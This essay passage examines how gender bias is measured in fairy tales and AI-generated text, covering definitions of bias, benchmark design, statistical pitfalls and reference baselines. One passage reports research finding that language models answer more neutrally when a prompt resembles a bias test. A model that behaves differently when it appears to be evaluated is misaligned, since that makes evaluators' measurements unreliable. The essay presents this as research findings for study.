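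This objection is, if anything, stronger for text. The fairy-tale study found significant differences in about a quarter of the 257 combinations it tested, and a bigger collection would yield more. Suppose an activity makes up 10% of male characters' events and 10.5% of female characters'. With 1,000 events for each gender, a researcher couldn't tell this difference from chance. With a million each, it would be far beyond any usual significance threshold, assuming the events were independent. Nearly every gap is statistically significant in a large enough corpus, so a gap isn't suspicious just because it is significant.

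In the example of the invented publishers, a lopsided list was informative because publishers who favored boys were four times as likely to have one as fair publishers. If fair publishers had lopsided lists just as often, we could learn nothing about the editors from one. So Heriot's point is best read as a limit on which gaps should be presumed to show bias. It rules out that presumption for a half-point difference in a corpus of millions, but not for a large gap that would be unusual without favoritism.

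Another worry is how people will act once a number can be used against them. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination.

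Narayanan, who has very different politics on this subject, raises a related problem. Companies sell software that they claim can predict job performance from short videos. In his lecture, he calls these tools "elaborate random number generators". Regulators mostly check whether such a tool passes Black and White applicants at similar rates. A tool whose scores are close to random can easily meet that standard, so useless tools pass the check and spread.

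Publishers could respond to a presumption of bias by swapping the names in half of a series. This would quickly equalize the numbers of male and female characters but leave every stereotype about, say, nurses and engineers intact. The stories about jobs that Chen and colleagues collected show roughly this pattern. Women outnumbered men, but the ranking of jobs by their share of women still followed the familiar stereotypes.

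### Invented people and stated assumptions

A presumption of bias is in one respect easier to justify for fiction than for employment. An employer with few women engineers can say that few women applied, and a historian can say that the parliament barred women. But someone who invents a dragon can't cite a fact about dragons to explain why it's male. Male characters are male because a person or a model made them so, which rules out innocent explanations of this kind.

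How much it removes depends on the fiction. History limits which characters can be women in a novel set aboard a 1943 submarine, and a retelling of "Cinderella" largely inherits its characters' genders from the original, but the talking animals had no such constraints.

This argument is also a problem for the critic, however, because if no outside fact requires 69% of events to involve male characters, none requires 50% either. Since the gap is a choice, it is fair to ask for reasons, but judging those reasons still requires a separate standard.

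Another argument for the fairy-tale study's approach is that it states its assumption openly. Many researchers adopt the same assumption without marking it as one. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Angelina Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025; not the Wang who worked on the fairy tales) gives examples from well-known tests of language models. It reports that HELM defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", and that DiscrimEval measures discrimination as differences in how likely a model is to say yes to people from different groups. Someone who disagrees with the fairy-tale study can reject one sentence in its ethics statement and keep all the odds ratios. HELM's definition has no separate premise to reject, because it treats the asymmetry itself as bias.

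Wang and colleagues ask for this kind of openness when a test is meant to show how things should be, because people can then contest the values behind it. That's a good reason to state an assumption. But it applies equally to a researcher who openly assumes that no gap is bias, so it doesn't support either default.

### Bias as a departure from a norm

On the account that Thomas Kelly defends in *Bias*, bias involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A difference between two groups is not by itself such a departure, so this philosophical objection doesn't depend on who bears the burden of proof. A review in Public Discourse gives the example of a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that sometimes errs because of faulty evidence needn't be biased, but if the judge believes that defendants of a certain race are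 probably guilty, the errors become systematic and the court is biased.

Kelly's account explains why arguments about gaps so often go unresolved. People with different norms will see different biases, and each side will tend to think the other is biased. Someone who thinks a collection should reflect the tradition will regard a new edition with 50% heroines as slanted toward women, while someone who thinks it should give girls as much to do as boys will regard the old edition as slanted toward men.

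It also separates a biased result from a biased process, since a fair procedure can produce a skewed outcome and an unfair one can produce an accurate outcome by luck. FairytaleQA chose popular stories without trying to favor either gender, but the collection could still fail a standard of equal treatment.

Kelly's definition has its own well-known problems. Kelly considers people who systematically mispronounce certain words or make the same mistake every time they do long division. They depart systematically from a standard, but it sounds odd to call them biased. One critic of the book adds people who keep making the same error in logic, and a basketball referee who calls a foul on the attacking player even when the defender moved into the way. The referee is consistently wrong but makes the mistake equally often against both teams, and so doesn't favor either. Kelly answers that the account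 is meant to capture the theoretically important notion near the everyday word, and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins.

These counterexamples don't support the normative assumption, though, because a charge of bias seems to require both a violated norm and an imbalance between two sides. The person doing long division violates a norm without favoring a side. A gender gap is an imbalance, but so far no one has identified a norm that it violates.

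One way to avoid the objection is to say that "bias" was only ever meant neutrally, as when people call a coin biased without blaming it. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, holds that the word fundamentally means a bent or tendency, and that bias in this sense is crucial to how people come to know the world. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, is suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense, and argues that Kelly can't use such a sense to defend the account against counterexamples. Kelly (2025), replying in *In Defense of Bias*, resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

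The dispute affects what a researcher can say when challenged. If Berker is right, "biased toward male characters" is already a criticism, and the researcher has to tell the reader what standard it rests on. Antony's view would let the researcher reply that "biased" was meant neutrally, but the researcher would then have to give up the criticism.

A dispute about psychology experiments supports Danks and London's point that whether something counts as bias depends on the standard. Cesario argued that acting on a stereotype might not be an error by statistical standards. Seppälä (2022) replied that psychologists may still have an ethical reason to call it one, because the decision reflects illegal and morally wrong discrimination. A story could likewise match the real share of women in a job and still fail a moral standard.

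### When treating groups differently is correct

Wang and colleagues point out that "discriminate" can mean telling groups apart or treating them unjustly, and argue that research on fair AI has confused the two. AI systems have sometimes failed to tell groups apart when they should have. Google's Gemini once produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and Claude answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

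The researchers reviewed 37 papers, collected up to July 2024, that introduced fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. In 32 of them, a model scores highest by treating groups identically. Only three made clear what the right answer should reflect and required the model to recognize a difference between groups.

They sort the benchmarks by what kind of answer is correct:

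- **Descriptive** questions are about facts, such as which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020.
- **Normative** questions depend on values, such as which of two assumptions about a person would do more harm.
- **Correlation** questions leave it open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. For example, a researcher has a model complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and compares the jobs.

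Correlation was the most common type, accounting for 23 of the 40 parts that made up the 37 benchmarks. Wang and colleagues put creative storytelling about characters in this category, and counts of who cleans and who kills in fairy tales seem to belong there too. They consider such tests useful for finding what to investigate further, but too vague to score. For instance, a model can't recognize the stereotype linking women with shopping unless it has learned the association, even though that association may seem harmful.

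For the other two types, they wrote eight new benchmarks. Each has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. One question describes a clothing store that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads and asks which item it might still refuse to allow. The correct answer is the baseball cap, not the hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice.

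The scoring uses two measures. On the questions where the groups differ, let *A* be the number of times the model picks the correct group, *B* the number of times it picks the wrong one, and *C* the number of times it answers that there is no difference. On the questions where the groups should be treated alike, let *D* and *E* be the number of times it wrongly picks the first or the second group. Then:

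$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad\qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

DiffAware measures how often a model correctly distinguishes between groups when it should. CtxtAware falls when the model distinguishes between them when it shouldn't. Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that have one, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the other questions. Its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would score 0 on DiffAware, despite a perfect score on most of the older benchmarks. A model that always picked a group, and picked correctly whenever there was a correct one, would score 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing gives a third on both.

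Between September and December 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

The most relevant result for gender gaps is that DiffAware fell in nearly every case when the researchers gave three of the larger models "debiasing" instructions. They tried four kinds, such as a request for an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes, and the main exception was a set of questions about asylum. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither women nor men were. Instructions to pay *more* attention to differences raised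 DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

These models are two years old and several generations behind, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems would do. But the case against treating every difference as a fault doesn't depend much on them, because the correct answer to the baseball cap question is the same whichever model gets it wrong.

The evidence bears less directly on fairy tales. Wang and colleagues chose questions that have a correct answer, given the facts or a stated value, and there is no correct answer to how often a princess should sweep. So someone could accept all of the evidence and still hold that any gap in fiction is bias, because no facts require one there.

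The clearest counterexamples in fiction are works that depict sexism in order to criticize it. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), Torvald Helmer calls his wife Nora a skylark and a squirrel and forbids her to eat macaroons. At the end she tells him that she has been his doll-wife, and leaves. A table of the words applied to women and men in the play would show a severe portrayal gap, with the woman described as a small animal or a toy. The gap is real, but Ibsen uses it to criticize sexism, and an editor who evened out the words would remove much of the play's point.

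If every gap counted as bias, we would have to condemn *A Doll's House* for what makes it a criticism of sexism. A critical purpose doesn't excuse every gap, though. An author can claim to be exposing cruelty while plainly enjoying it, and one play like Ibsen's would do little to explain a pattern across 278 tales.

### Three strengths of the assumption

The normative assumption could mean that a gap is bias, that a gap is evidence of bias until shown otherwise, or that a gap is only a reason to check for bias. Toro Isaza and colleagues use the word "indicative", which suggests the second meaning, but they call each significant difference bias when they report results. The spellchecker-like tool they had in mind needs only the third.

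The claim that a gap *is* bias has very little support. Narayanan's view that inequality and discrimination are inseparable comes closest to supporting it, but that view concerns people whose disadvantages carry over from one job or generation to the next. A girl in a Norwegian tale carries no disadvantage into the next tale. Kelly's account and the examples of the hijab and Ibsen's play also count against the claim. HELM makes it true by definition, but then "bias" just means a difference, which isn't necessarily objectionable.

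Whether a gap is presumptive evidence of bias depends on the gap. Most of Narayanan's argument supports the presumption, because background evidence can make discrimination the most likely explanation and compounding can hide discrimination from anyone who demands direct proof. Secret training data and the freedom of fiction also strengthen the presumption. Heriot's objection weakens it for small gaps and for any gap that would be common without favoritism. The presumption also needs a standard that both sides accept, because without one it is unclear what is being presumed.

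On these terms, the near-absence of feminine animals in AI-written stories is quite strong evidence of bias, at least for anyone who thinks a talking animal should be as likely to be female as male. The gap is huge, and the prompts didn't require it. The gap in who does the cleaning in the fairy tales is weaker evidence, because the tales come from societies where women did most of the cleaning, and a teller who merely described home life would produce the same gap. The higher rate of defiance among female characters is weaker evidence still. A teller who wanted to present women as submissive would be less likely to produce it, so it can't be evidence of that bias, though it might point to some other one.

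The claim that a gap is a reason to look is much less demanding, because it requires no agreed standard and no view about the cause. Wang and colleagues accept it for the same kind of open-ended test that they decline to score. Heriot's objection has little force here, since checking sixty-odd event types is tedious but unfair to nobody. The main danger is assuming that a text with no gap needs no checking, which would mean skipping the textbook that hid a parliament's exclusion of women.

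## Checking whether the measurement created the gap

Whether to presume bias matters only if the tales contain a gap. Several programs run in sequence produced the figure of 69% for the share of events that went to male characters, and each program makes mistakes. The first step is to check whether those mistakes created the gap.

A measurement can fail because it is unreliable or because it lacks construct validity. It is reliable if random error doesn't change it much, and it has construct validity if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg, then 64, then 73 for the same person is unreliable. If it showed 70 kg every time, it would be reliable but still not a valid measure of the person's fitness. Psychologists who design intelligence tests use both ideas, and *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) recommends them to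 people who measure bias in language software.

### Characters the software misses

Suppose a collection of novels contains 500 women and 500 men. Software finds 80% of the women and 95% of the men, perhaps because the novels more often refer to women by phrases like "the doctor's wife" than by name. It reports 400 women and 475 men, a split of 46 to 54 instead of 50 to 50. This result is reliable in the sense that the software will produce it on every run, and a larger collection would make the false gap look more certain.

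If the software assigns the characters it gets wrong to the other gender instead of skipping them, the reported gap widens to 425 women and 575 men.

The software in the example found a respectable 87.5% of the characters, but that overall figure doesn't show that it missed more women than men. Detecting the error requires a separate figure for each gender, which means having people label a random sample by hand. A hundred women and a hundred men would be enough to tell 80% from 95%. The researcher can then divide each count by the share found. Here 400/0.80 and 475/0.95 both equal 500, so the corrected counts show no gap.

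TeBlunthuis (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, argues that even highly accurate software can make errors that distort statistics calculated from its labels, and finds that communication researchers mostly ignore the problem. The paper also shows that hand-labeled samples can correct for such errors, so even fairly inaccurate software can be useful.

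Real error rates can be much less lopsided than the invented ones. Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, used BookNLP, the program that also identified characters in the fairy tales. Of the characters it labeled as women, 94.7% were women, and it found 83.1% of all the women. For men the figures were 91.3% and 85.7%. Multiplying each count by the first figure and dividing by the second raises the count of women by about 14% and the count of men by about 7%. If the program counted equal numbers of women and men, the true split would be about 52% women and 48% men.

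For the fairy tales, people checked 188 sentences from 11 stories and found that the software got the character's gender right 97.4% of the time, which means about five errors. That is too few to show whether it does worse on one gender. But suppose a third of the sentences were about female characters and all five errors turned a female character into a male one. The software would then be mislabeling about 8% of female characters, and the true split of events would be roughly 66 to 34 instead of 69 to 31, so mislabeling on this scale can't explain the gap.

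It's harder to rule out missed characters, because the checkers judged only characters that the software had already extracted. The 97.4% would be just as high if the software had overlooked half the women in the tales. But omissions alone could turn an even split of events into 69 to 31 only if the software caught female characters' events less than half as often as male characters' events. Anyone who compared the output with a few tales would probably notice a difference that large.

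Measurement errors distort finer-grained results more easily. Toro Isaza and colleagues report that BookNLP doesn't connect a description such as "the girl" with a name such as "Cinderella", so it may treat one heroine as two characters. If it labels both female, the female share of events doesn't change. But if Cinderella sweeps and then "the girl" weeps, the sequence is lost. This would distort the comparison between genders if the tales used such descriptions more for heroines than for heroes, which someone could check by counting them in a few stories.

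The software and the checkers agreed on which events were important to the plot only 73.4% of the time. The researchers thought this was partly because the question is subjective. The software assigned the right role in the event, such as agent or patient, 87.2% of the time. It also recorded events that characters only intended or imagined, so a wolf who plans to eat a girl may be counted as having eaten her.

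Errors like these don't necessarily exaggerate a gap. If cleaning actually makes up 8% of female characters' events and 2% of male characters', the odds ratio is 4.3. If the software mistakes 3% of both genders' other events for cleaning, the measured shares become 10.8% and 4.9%, and the odds ratio falls to 2.3. Mistakes that affect both genders equally tend to make a portrayal gap look smaller, so the software's inaccuracy is a weak objection unless someone shows that it's more inaccurate for one gender.

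The collection itself can contain errors. Mandell (2019), in *Gender and Cultural Analytics*, recounts how Matthew Jockers, who compared the styles of male and female novelists, found that his dataset contained duplicates and counted some three-volume novels as three separate books. After he fixed these errors, his chart of the gender difference looked much less dramatic.

A second, separately built collection is a good test for mistakes of this kind. Underwood and colleagues studied 104,000 works of fiction, mostly from university libraries, and found that the share of character description devoted to women fell from the mid-nineteenth century to the early 1960s. They had expected the opposite and wondered whether they had made an error, so they repeated the count on novels that another team had selected by hand. They found the decline there too. Women's share of authors had also fallen,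 from about half to about a quarter. They checked this against four years of *Publishers Weekly* listings, assigning the authors' genders themselves. Only 56% of the fiction they sampled from the listings was in the main collection, but the decline in the listings looked, if anything, steeper.

BookNLP was also about equally accurate for books from different periods, so its errors could have created a false gap but couldn't easily have created a false trend.

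### Results that luck could produce

If female and male characters did the same things, about 5% of the fairy-tale study's 257 tests, or 13, would still be significant by chance. The study found about 64 significant differences, so most of them are probably real, but perhaps one in five is due to chance, and there is no way to tell which ones.

The number of flukes may well be higher than 13, because the study's intervals can fail for rare events. Suppose an event happens five times in the whole collection, in five different tales, and always to a male character. Since 69% of all events involve male characters, this would happen by chance about 16% of the time (0.69⁵). But resampling the tales never produces a female example, because the collection has none, so the interval falls entirely on the male side of 1 and the event looks significantly male.

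The opposite chance result, five female characters out of five, has a probability of only 0.3%, so this flaw mostly adds false results that lean male. It's probably most serious for the two-event sequences, a quarter of which occur exactly five times. About twice as many sequences leaned male as leaned female, and this flaw could account for some of that imbalance.

Statisticians have two standard ways of correcting for running many tests. Both use the p-value, which is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference.

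The **Bonferroni correction** divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so 257 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0002. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but many real differences fail to meet the stricter threshold.

The **Benjamini-Hochberg procedure** limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The researcher ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

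$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and then reports the results ranked 1 to *k*. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported results should be flukes. That suits an exploratory study, where a few mistakes are tolerable.

Toro Isaza and colleagues don't mention either correction when describing their method, but their published intervals give a rough idea of which results would survive. The results for cooking and cleaning would probably pass even Bonferroni. The one for defying authority would probably fail Bonferroni but pass Benjamini-Hochberg. The finding that female characters were more often punished or rebuked, with an interval of 1.1 to 9.5, would probably fail both. This last result matters because it was the only numerical hint that the tales present disobedience as a fault in girls.

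(Applying Bonferroni properly would also take far more than the study's 1,000 resamples. The intervals would have to cover 99.98% of them, which leaves a tenth of one resample beyond each end.)

Another solution is to run fewer tests. Testing only the 16 stereotyped classes of event, once for agents and once for patients, would have produced only one or two flukes, though it would have missed surprises outside those classes.

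Even a single test can mislead when the sample is small. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023) trained 200 models to guess people's occupations from short biographies, using 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. They kept the mix of genders within each occupation constant. For surgeons, most of the smaller samples produced a model that was worse at recognizing women, but some produced one that was worse at recognizing men. A company that trained one model on one small sample could have reported either result in good faith. Even 10,000 biographies is a small sample for this purpose, because the models predicted "surgeon" only about 41 times in the test portion.

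### Significant and substantial

A statistically significant difference isn't necessarily substantial. Mandell cites Ben Merriman's example that if novelists were sorted by whether they have long or short noses, the two groups' novels would also differ significantly in a large enough dataset.

One remedy is to choose a minimum size before looking at the results and apply it to the end of the interval closest to no difference, not to the estimate. If the minimum odds ratio were 1.5, cleaning would count as a substantial difference because its interval starts at 2.0. Being punished or rebuked wouldn't count, even though its estimate is 3.5, because its interval starts below 1.5.

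A large ratio can also describe something very rare. Fighting battles had an odds ratio of 8.5, but only 14 of the 33,577 events in the tales are battles, so at most one tale in twenty has any. Someone worried about what children absorb from the tales might reasonably care more about a smaller ratio for a common event.

A few texts can also account for most of a gap. Mandell describes research by the linguist Kate Harrington, who found that differences between women's and men's speech depended heavily on a few people who exaggerated them, while most of the women talked much like most of the men. The equivalent check for a corpus is to remove the few tales that contribute most to a gap and measure it again.

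The meaning of a significance test is less obvious when the corpus contains everything the researcher is interested in. In these 278 tales, male characters take part in 69% of the events. If the question is only about these tales, that figure may contain labeling errors but has no sampling error, because it covers every tale. The same is true of a count of every biography on Wikipedia on a given day.

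Even with a complete corpus, a test can help show whether the pattern would hold in fairy tales generally, but only if the 278 are representative. It can also show whether the gap is bigger than would be likely if the characters' genders had been assigned by coin toss. If a publisher has only ever issued three books, all with boy heroes, the gap in its list is certain. But coin tosses would produce three boys one time in eight, so the gap is a poor basis for a theory about the publisher.

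Generating more stories with a language model reduces the sampling error, but even a very narrow confidence interval applies only to the prompts used.

### Scores made from word vectors

Instead of counting, many researchers measure a gap with word embeddings, in which software gives each word in a corpus a list of numbers called a vector. The software adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" end up close together because both tend to appear near "hospital" and "patient". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

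To get a gender score for a word *x*, the researcher compares it with a list *A* of female words, such as "she", "woman" and "daughter", and a list *B* of male ones:

$$\text{score}(x) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(v_x, v_a) \;-\; \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(v_x, v_b)$$

If "sewing" has an average similarity of 0.42 with the female words and 0.30 with the male words, its score is 0.12, which leans female. This method is useful because it can pick up indirect associations. "Sewing" could score as female because it appears near "apron" and "apron" appears near "she", even if "sewing" and "she" rarely appear together.

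Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that these scores partly measure how common a word is. They built embeddings from the English Wikipedia with two popular methods, GloVe and skip-gram. With both, very common words tended to score as male, and with GloVe, rare words tended to score as female. To test whether this was because common words really do appear more often near male words, they shuffled all the words in Wikipedia into random order, five separate times. Each word was still as common as before, but its neighbors were now random. A sound measure should therefore have found no association with gender, yet the common words still scored as male.

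They suspect the cause is an imbalance in the lists. "He" appears 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" only 3.5 million times, and embeddings are known to reflect a word's frequency as well as its meaning. If they are right, thousands of unrelated words appear masculine because the corpus mentions men more often, and a presence gap can be mistaken for a portrayal gap.

A simpler score avoids most of this. It compares how often a word appears near the female words with how often it appears near the male words:

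$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

If "sewing" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words near female words and 10 of every 10,000 near male words, the score is the log of the ratio, log 2, or about 0.69. Valentini and colleagues found no clear link between this score and word frequency, though the score leaned slightly male throughout and was noisy for rare words. It also doesn't capture the indirect associations that make embeddings attractive.

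Even a sound score can be hard to interpret. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that a score twice as high needn't mean twice as much bias. They compare the problem to testing children by asking them to calculate 8!, 9! and 10! (8! is 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1). A child who gets two right isn't twice as good at arithmetic as a child who gets one right, and the many children who get none right all receive the same score, even if their abilities differ.

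Two measures can even move in opposite directions on the same data. When Jourdan and colleagues removed pronouns, first names and other signs of gender from their biographies, the models labeled more women as surgeons. One measure moved in women's favor because the models correctly recognized more of the women who were surgeons. But a smaller share of the women they labeled as surgeons really were surgeons, so another measure moved against women. Both measures were calculated correctly, and the choice between them depends on whether the worry is about overlooking women surgeons or mislabeling women who do something else.

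The shuffling test would work for fairy tales too. A researcher could randomly reassign the characters' genders, leave their actions unchanged, run all 257 tests, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. The average number of "significant" results per round would show how many the method produces when gender makes no difference. The shuffling would also show the problem with rare events, without anyone having to work out the theory.

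### Asking a language model in different words

For language models, the wording of the prompt is part of the measurement. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six models preferred for a person with a physical attribute such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction typical of a test. In one task, they changed "the word that immediately comes to mind" to "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind".

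They measured the shift between two wordings by adding up the changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and dividing by two. Suppose one wording gives 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they", and another gives 30%, 25% and 45%. The changes are 40, 5 and 35 points, which add up to 80, so the shift is 40 points, or 0.4. A shift of 0 means the answers are identical, and 1 means they are completely different.

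The average shift was about 0.5 for most of the models, though Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive than the others. Mentioning gender generally made more difference than adding instructions. When the prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, the models used "he" less and "they" more, so a model could look fairly neutral in a test and go back to "he" in ordinary use. Gao and Kreiss also reworded the prompts of two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, and the measured bias shifted and sometimes reversed.

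They don't conclude that the models know they are being tested. Text about gender bias uses more neutral language than most other text, and a model that has learned this pattern would behave the same way.

Van der Wal and colleagues point out that different versions of a test should agree only if they are meant to be equivalent, and asking for a word isn't equivalent to asking for a gendered pronoun. Some of this large shift is therefore the right response to a different question and doesn't show that the test is unreliable. The reversals in the published benchmarks are more worrying, because people had treated those results as facts about the models, not the prompts. The six models are small and old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

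The measured gap also depends on how the researcher records the model's answer. A model might give "he" a probability of 51% and "they" 49% under one wording, and the reverse under another. Each probability has changed by only two percentage points, but a researcher who records only the likelier pronoun will see a reversal. Gao and Kreiss found that counting the pronouns in generated text gave larger shifts than comparing probabilities.

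A test can also give stable results that don't predict anything about the texts people want. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short, artificial tests with three longer writing tasks. One short test checked whom the model took "he" to refer to in sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Another measured whether the next word after "accountant is" was more likely to be male or female. The longer tasks were bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. All the tests covered the same 40 occupations.

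The researchers used three measures:

- **Neutrality** is the average distance from an even split, whichever gender is ahead.
- **Skew** is the average lead of male over female.
- **Stereotype** is the average lead of the gender that is stereotypical for the job.

Skew and the neutrality score can differ a lot. If a model made everyone male in 20 of the 40 jobs, such as engineer, and everyone female in the other 20, such as nurse, its skew would be 0, which looks perfect, but its neutrality score would be 1, the worst possible.

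Among three sizes of the Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on the short test by all three measures, but on the longer tasks it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three of nine on average. Results also differed between the longer tasks, so a model that did well on bedtime stories might do badly on language exercises.

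The study covers only three Llama models and four from another family, all from 2022 and 2023, which is too few to distinguish a weak relationship from none. But it does shift the burden of proof onto anyone who uses a short test to make claims about stories. It is safer to measure the stories themselves, as Muthukumarana and colleagues did with AI-written bedtime stories, generating them repeatedly across different models, cultural settings and narrators. They found more agency (roughly, ambition and control) in stories for sons and more communion (warmth and connection) in those for daughters.

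### Two genders and "unknown"

The fairy-tale study's "unknown" category may include women whom the software failed to recognize as women, as well as characters without a stated gender. If there are many such women, part of the measured gap is a classification error. Checking fifty of the "unknown" characters by hand would give a fair idea of how common this error is.

Underwood and colleagues left out first-person narrators because "I" doesn't indicate gender. If a novel's heroine narrates it, the count would therefore leave out its most important woman.

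*Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveyed 176 papers on gender bias in language software. In the first batch, 118 of 126 papers treated gender as binary, as did 41 of 50 in a later batch. Almost half of the papers in each batch never clearly defined gender. Some papers acknowledged non-binary people in a footnote but left them out of the analysis.

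Devinney and colleagues object partly because this erases people and partly because it leads to bad measurement. Researchers usually infer gender from clues such as first names, but "Jean" is usually a man's name in French and a woman's in English. Keeping only the names with an obvious gender skews the data toward the cultural majority. Researchers who use word lists that pair male and female terms assume that the terms in each pair differ only in gender, but "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" isn't. Devinney and colleagues consider pronouns one of the better options in English, particularly if the researcher looks for more than "he" and "she".

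Mandell further objects that researchers who sort everything into male and female will find differences between the two, and may then present them as facts about women and men. Jan Rybicki tried to identify the gender of anonymous novelists from their vocabulary. Two published lists of "male" and "female" words failed on his collection, so he made a new one and removed some authors who were hard to classify, including William Godwin, a man who wrote sentimental novels. At Mandell's request, Rybicki also compared works by Mary Wollstonecraft with works by Godwin and Samuel Johnson. Her novels resembled Godwin's, and her essays were closer to Johnson's than to her own novels. A list of "female" words may therefore partly be a list of words from sentimental novels, which would be a failure of construct validity.

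Mandell wants critics to keep counting, but to use more categories, such as women writing as men, and to rerun the analysis with different settings to see which results hold.

Underwood and colleagues defend counting in two categories by saying that they are studying the public roles people were expected to play, not anyone's private identity. Nearly all the fiction in their collection presents its characters as men or women, so those categories describe the books. Using them also let the researchers find evidence against a fixed difference between male and female characters, because the language used for the two became steadily less distinct over about 170 years.

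The same reply works for most old fairy tales, where a princess is female in the text whatever anyone thinks about gender in general. It works much less well for recent fiction with non-binary characters, because sorting characters by "he" and "she" misdescribes the books.

Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, makes a different criticism, drawing on queer studies, which examines how societies define sex, gender and sexuality. Calado thinks the trouble is a habit of thinking in opposites, which goes beyond the two genders. It leads people to treat bias as either present or absent, and so as something a single score can capture, although such a score can't separate stereotypes from insults or from underrepresentation. In one study that Calado discusses, names that appeared less often in the training text, typically those of minority groups, got more negative scores, so underrepresentation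 looked like hostility.

The other result is the idea that bias is zero-sum and that making the two genders symmetrical would remove it. Calado's example is a technique that adjusts embeddings until "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather".

The first point is a good reason to report several measures separately. Toro Isaza and colleagues largely do this by giving an odds ratio for each type of event, though their headline figure combines all the types. The second point is harder to address with better counting, because the odds ratio is designed with 1 as its neutral value.

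An added category may not contain what its name suggests. In an earlier project on news articles, Devinney and colleagues had a category for people who were gendered but neither men nor women. They found that it mostly contained groups of men and women together. The articles mentioned almost no non-binary people, so the researchers had to collect more text from elsewhere.

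## Choosing what an unbiased text would look like

Even when a gap is real and not a product of the software, a researcher who wants to call it bias has to say what the text should have looked like. Kelly argues that bias is a departure from a norm. If so, the norm for a count of women and men is usually a baseline distribution to compare the text with.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six recent language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the invented executives were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an even split would be 50%. These results don't show which of these figures, if any, is the right comparison.

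The share of executives who are women is above all three figures in all six models, so here the choice of figure only changes how large the departure is. But a model that made 40% of its executives women would have too many by the first figure and too few by the other two.

### Naming the reference

Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that bias is always relative, so anyone who measures it must state what "no bias" would look like. Their example is translation software that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training text. The software has no bias relative to that text but may have a lot relative to some standard for society.

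Their method takes three steps. The researcher counts how often each gender appears with some concept, such as how many passages about scientists mention a woman, then turns the counts into shares, and finally measures how far those shares are from the shares in a chosen reference. With two genders, the default score is:

$$\text{bias} = |p_f - r_f| + |p_m - r_m|$$

Here $p_f$ and $p_m$ are the female and male shares in the text, and $r_f$ and $r_m$ are the shares in the reference. A score of 0 means the text matches the reference. If 77% of the chief executives in a model's text are women, the score is 0.88 (0.44 + 0.44) when the reference is the real shares among chief executives and 0.54 (0.27 + 0.27) when it is an even split.

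People who define bias as any asymmetry, as HELM does, also use a reference, although they don't mention it. Bommasani and Liang point out that this definition is the special case in which the reference is an even split.

The method has no rule for choosing a reference, so a company could, for example, calculate the score against five references and publish only the lowest. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the reference before they see the results, or by reporting scores against several.

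### Equal shares

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) uses soccer to illustrate two of the main candidate standards. One is the association found in the training text or real-world statistics, and the other is an ideal world in which soccer is equally close to "man" and "woman". In the paper's diagram, the model's link between "man" and soccer is somewhat stronger than the first standard and a good deal stronger than the second.

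Equal shares need no statistics, and they suit invented characters, whose gender no outside fact settles.

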